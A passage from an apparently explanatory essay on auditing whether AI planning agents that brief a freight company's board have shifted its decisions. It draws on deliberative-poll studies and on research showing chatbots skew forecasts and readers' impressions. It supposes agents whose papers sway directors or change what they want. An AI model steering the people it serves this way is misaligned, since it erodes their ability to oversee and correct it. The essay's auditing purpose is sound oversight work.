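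The design needs at least two decision makers for every period it covers, so a trial over four quarters would need at least eight boards, and many more for a precise answer. The freight company has only one board. A supplier that sells planning agents to a hundred boards could run the trial, but it would be testing its own product.

### Deliberative polls

Political scientists have long studied what people would think if they had better information. In a deliberative poll, a method associated with James Fishkin of Stanford University, organizers survey a random sample of the public and then bring them together to discuss the issues. Participants read balanced briefing papers, question opposing experts, and then answer the same survey again.

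*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on a poll of this kind held in Dallas in September 2019. Over a long weekend, 523 American voters discussed 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13. Experts with opposing views checked the briefing papers, and participants gave their final answers in confidential questionnaires. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while Democratic opposition to this rose from 58% to 75%. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending, and their answers hardly changed.

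The control group makes it unlikely that outside events caused the shift, but it doesn't show which part of the weekend did. In *The problems of deliberative polls*, the political scientist Arthur Lupia raised this objection to an earlier European poll. He also wanted its organizers to make the implied claim that deliberation improves opinions testable, and to compare participants with a control group weeks and months later.

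J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* describes an experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, that separated the effect of discussion from that of reading briefing papers. The 133 participants received briefing papers on two local issues, an airport expansion and the sharing of property tax revenue. The researchers chose at random which issue each group discussed first, and surveyed everyone halfway through. People who had discussed revenue sharing had changed their views on it dramatically, while those who had only received the briefing paper had not. Discussion had a smaller effect on views about the airport, which the local newspaper had covered in 74 articles over the previous year, compared with seven mentions of revenue sharing.

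This suggests that an auditor who only sends directors an independent paper may underestimate how far their views would move if they discussed it. But *Deliberative distortions* warns that people in a group may converge on one view because of the group's social dynamics rather than the arguments, as could happen on a board of seven with a forceful chair.

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed both Dallas groups again ten months later and found that participants had moved much of the way back to their earlier views. Compared with the control group, the long-term effect on their policy views appeared to be gone. Fishkin and colleagues argue that such a poll is meant to show what people think while the arguments are fresh, and that people naturally move back when they return to their usual sources. I find this convincing for a board that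 votes at the end of the weekend. If the vote comes a year later, after four more of the agents' papers, the auditor will need a record of what the directors thought at the time.

The weekend also had a lasting effect on participants, who shortly before the 2020 election favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater political engagement. An auditor who runs a similar exercise with a board may also change the directors he is trying to measure.

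### Reading the result

As with Team B, the 18-point gap shows that the source of the papers matters, but it does not show which source is right. If a fully informed board would have approved 48 of the 60 proposals in each group, the agents' papers won at least seven approvals too many and the independent papers at least four too few.

Later events can sometimes show which source was better. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes how nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked to their peers became more cautious and more accurate. The auditor can likewise check traffic forecasts against actual traffic, but cannot score views on how much the regions matter this way.

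If the auditor finds no gap, the reason may be that both papers share a slant. Röttger and colleagues tested Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT as writing assistants and measured how each changed readers' impressions of the writer. All three models shifted impressions significantly in the same direction on 18 of 20 scales, and no two shifted them significantly in opposite directions on any scale. If the independent adviser drafts with one such model and the agents run on another, the board might approve 55 of 60 proposals whichever paper it reads. The board might also approve the same number with either paper if the agents had already changed what the directors want.

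### Four baselines for the depots

These checks give the auditor three alternatives to the board's present endorsement. The table compares them, using "frame-robust choice" for a choice that stays the same under every fair wording, as in Bernheim and Rangel's test. The last row assumes that the outside adviser identified the four depots that were permanently losing customers.

| Baseline | What it says about the depots | What it needs | How it fails |
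|---|---|---|---|
| Present endorsement | Close eight. | A vote on the agents' papers | The agents helped to produce the vote. |
| Frame-robust choice | Don't close all twelve. It can't choose between closing eight and borrowing to save them all. | Votes on several fair wordings | It gives no answer where wording matters most, and it misses changed wishes. |
| Earlier wishes | Keep all twelve, unless losses exceed the recorded limit. | A sealed and dated record, with reasons | It can hold the board to a view that the board had good reason to drop. |
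| Independently briefed view | Close the four failing depots. | A second source with its own data, and time to discuss it | The second source may have its own slant, or share the agents'. |

No row supports closing all twelve depots while losses stay within the recorded limit, so if the agents closed all twelve under that condition, the auditor could report drift without choosing a baseline. If they closed eight, his verdict would depend on the baseline. He would find no drift from present endorsement, four closures too many by the independently briefed view, and eight too many by the year-one resolution.
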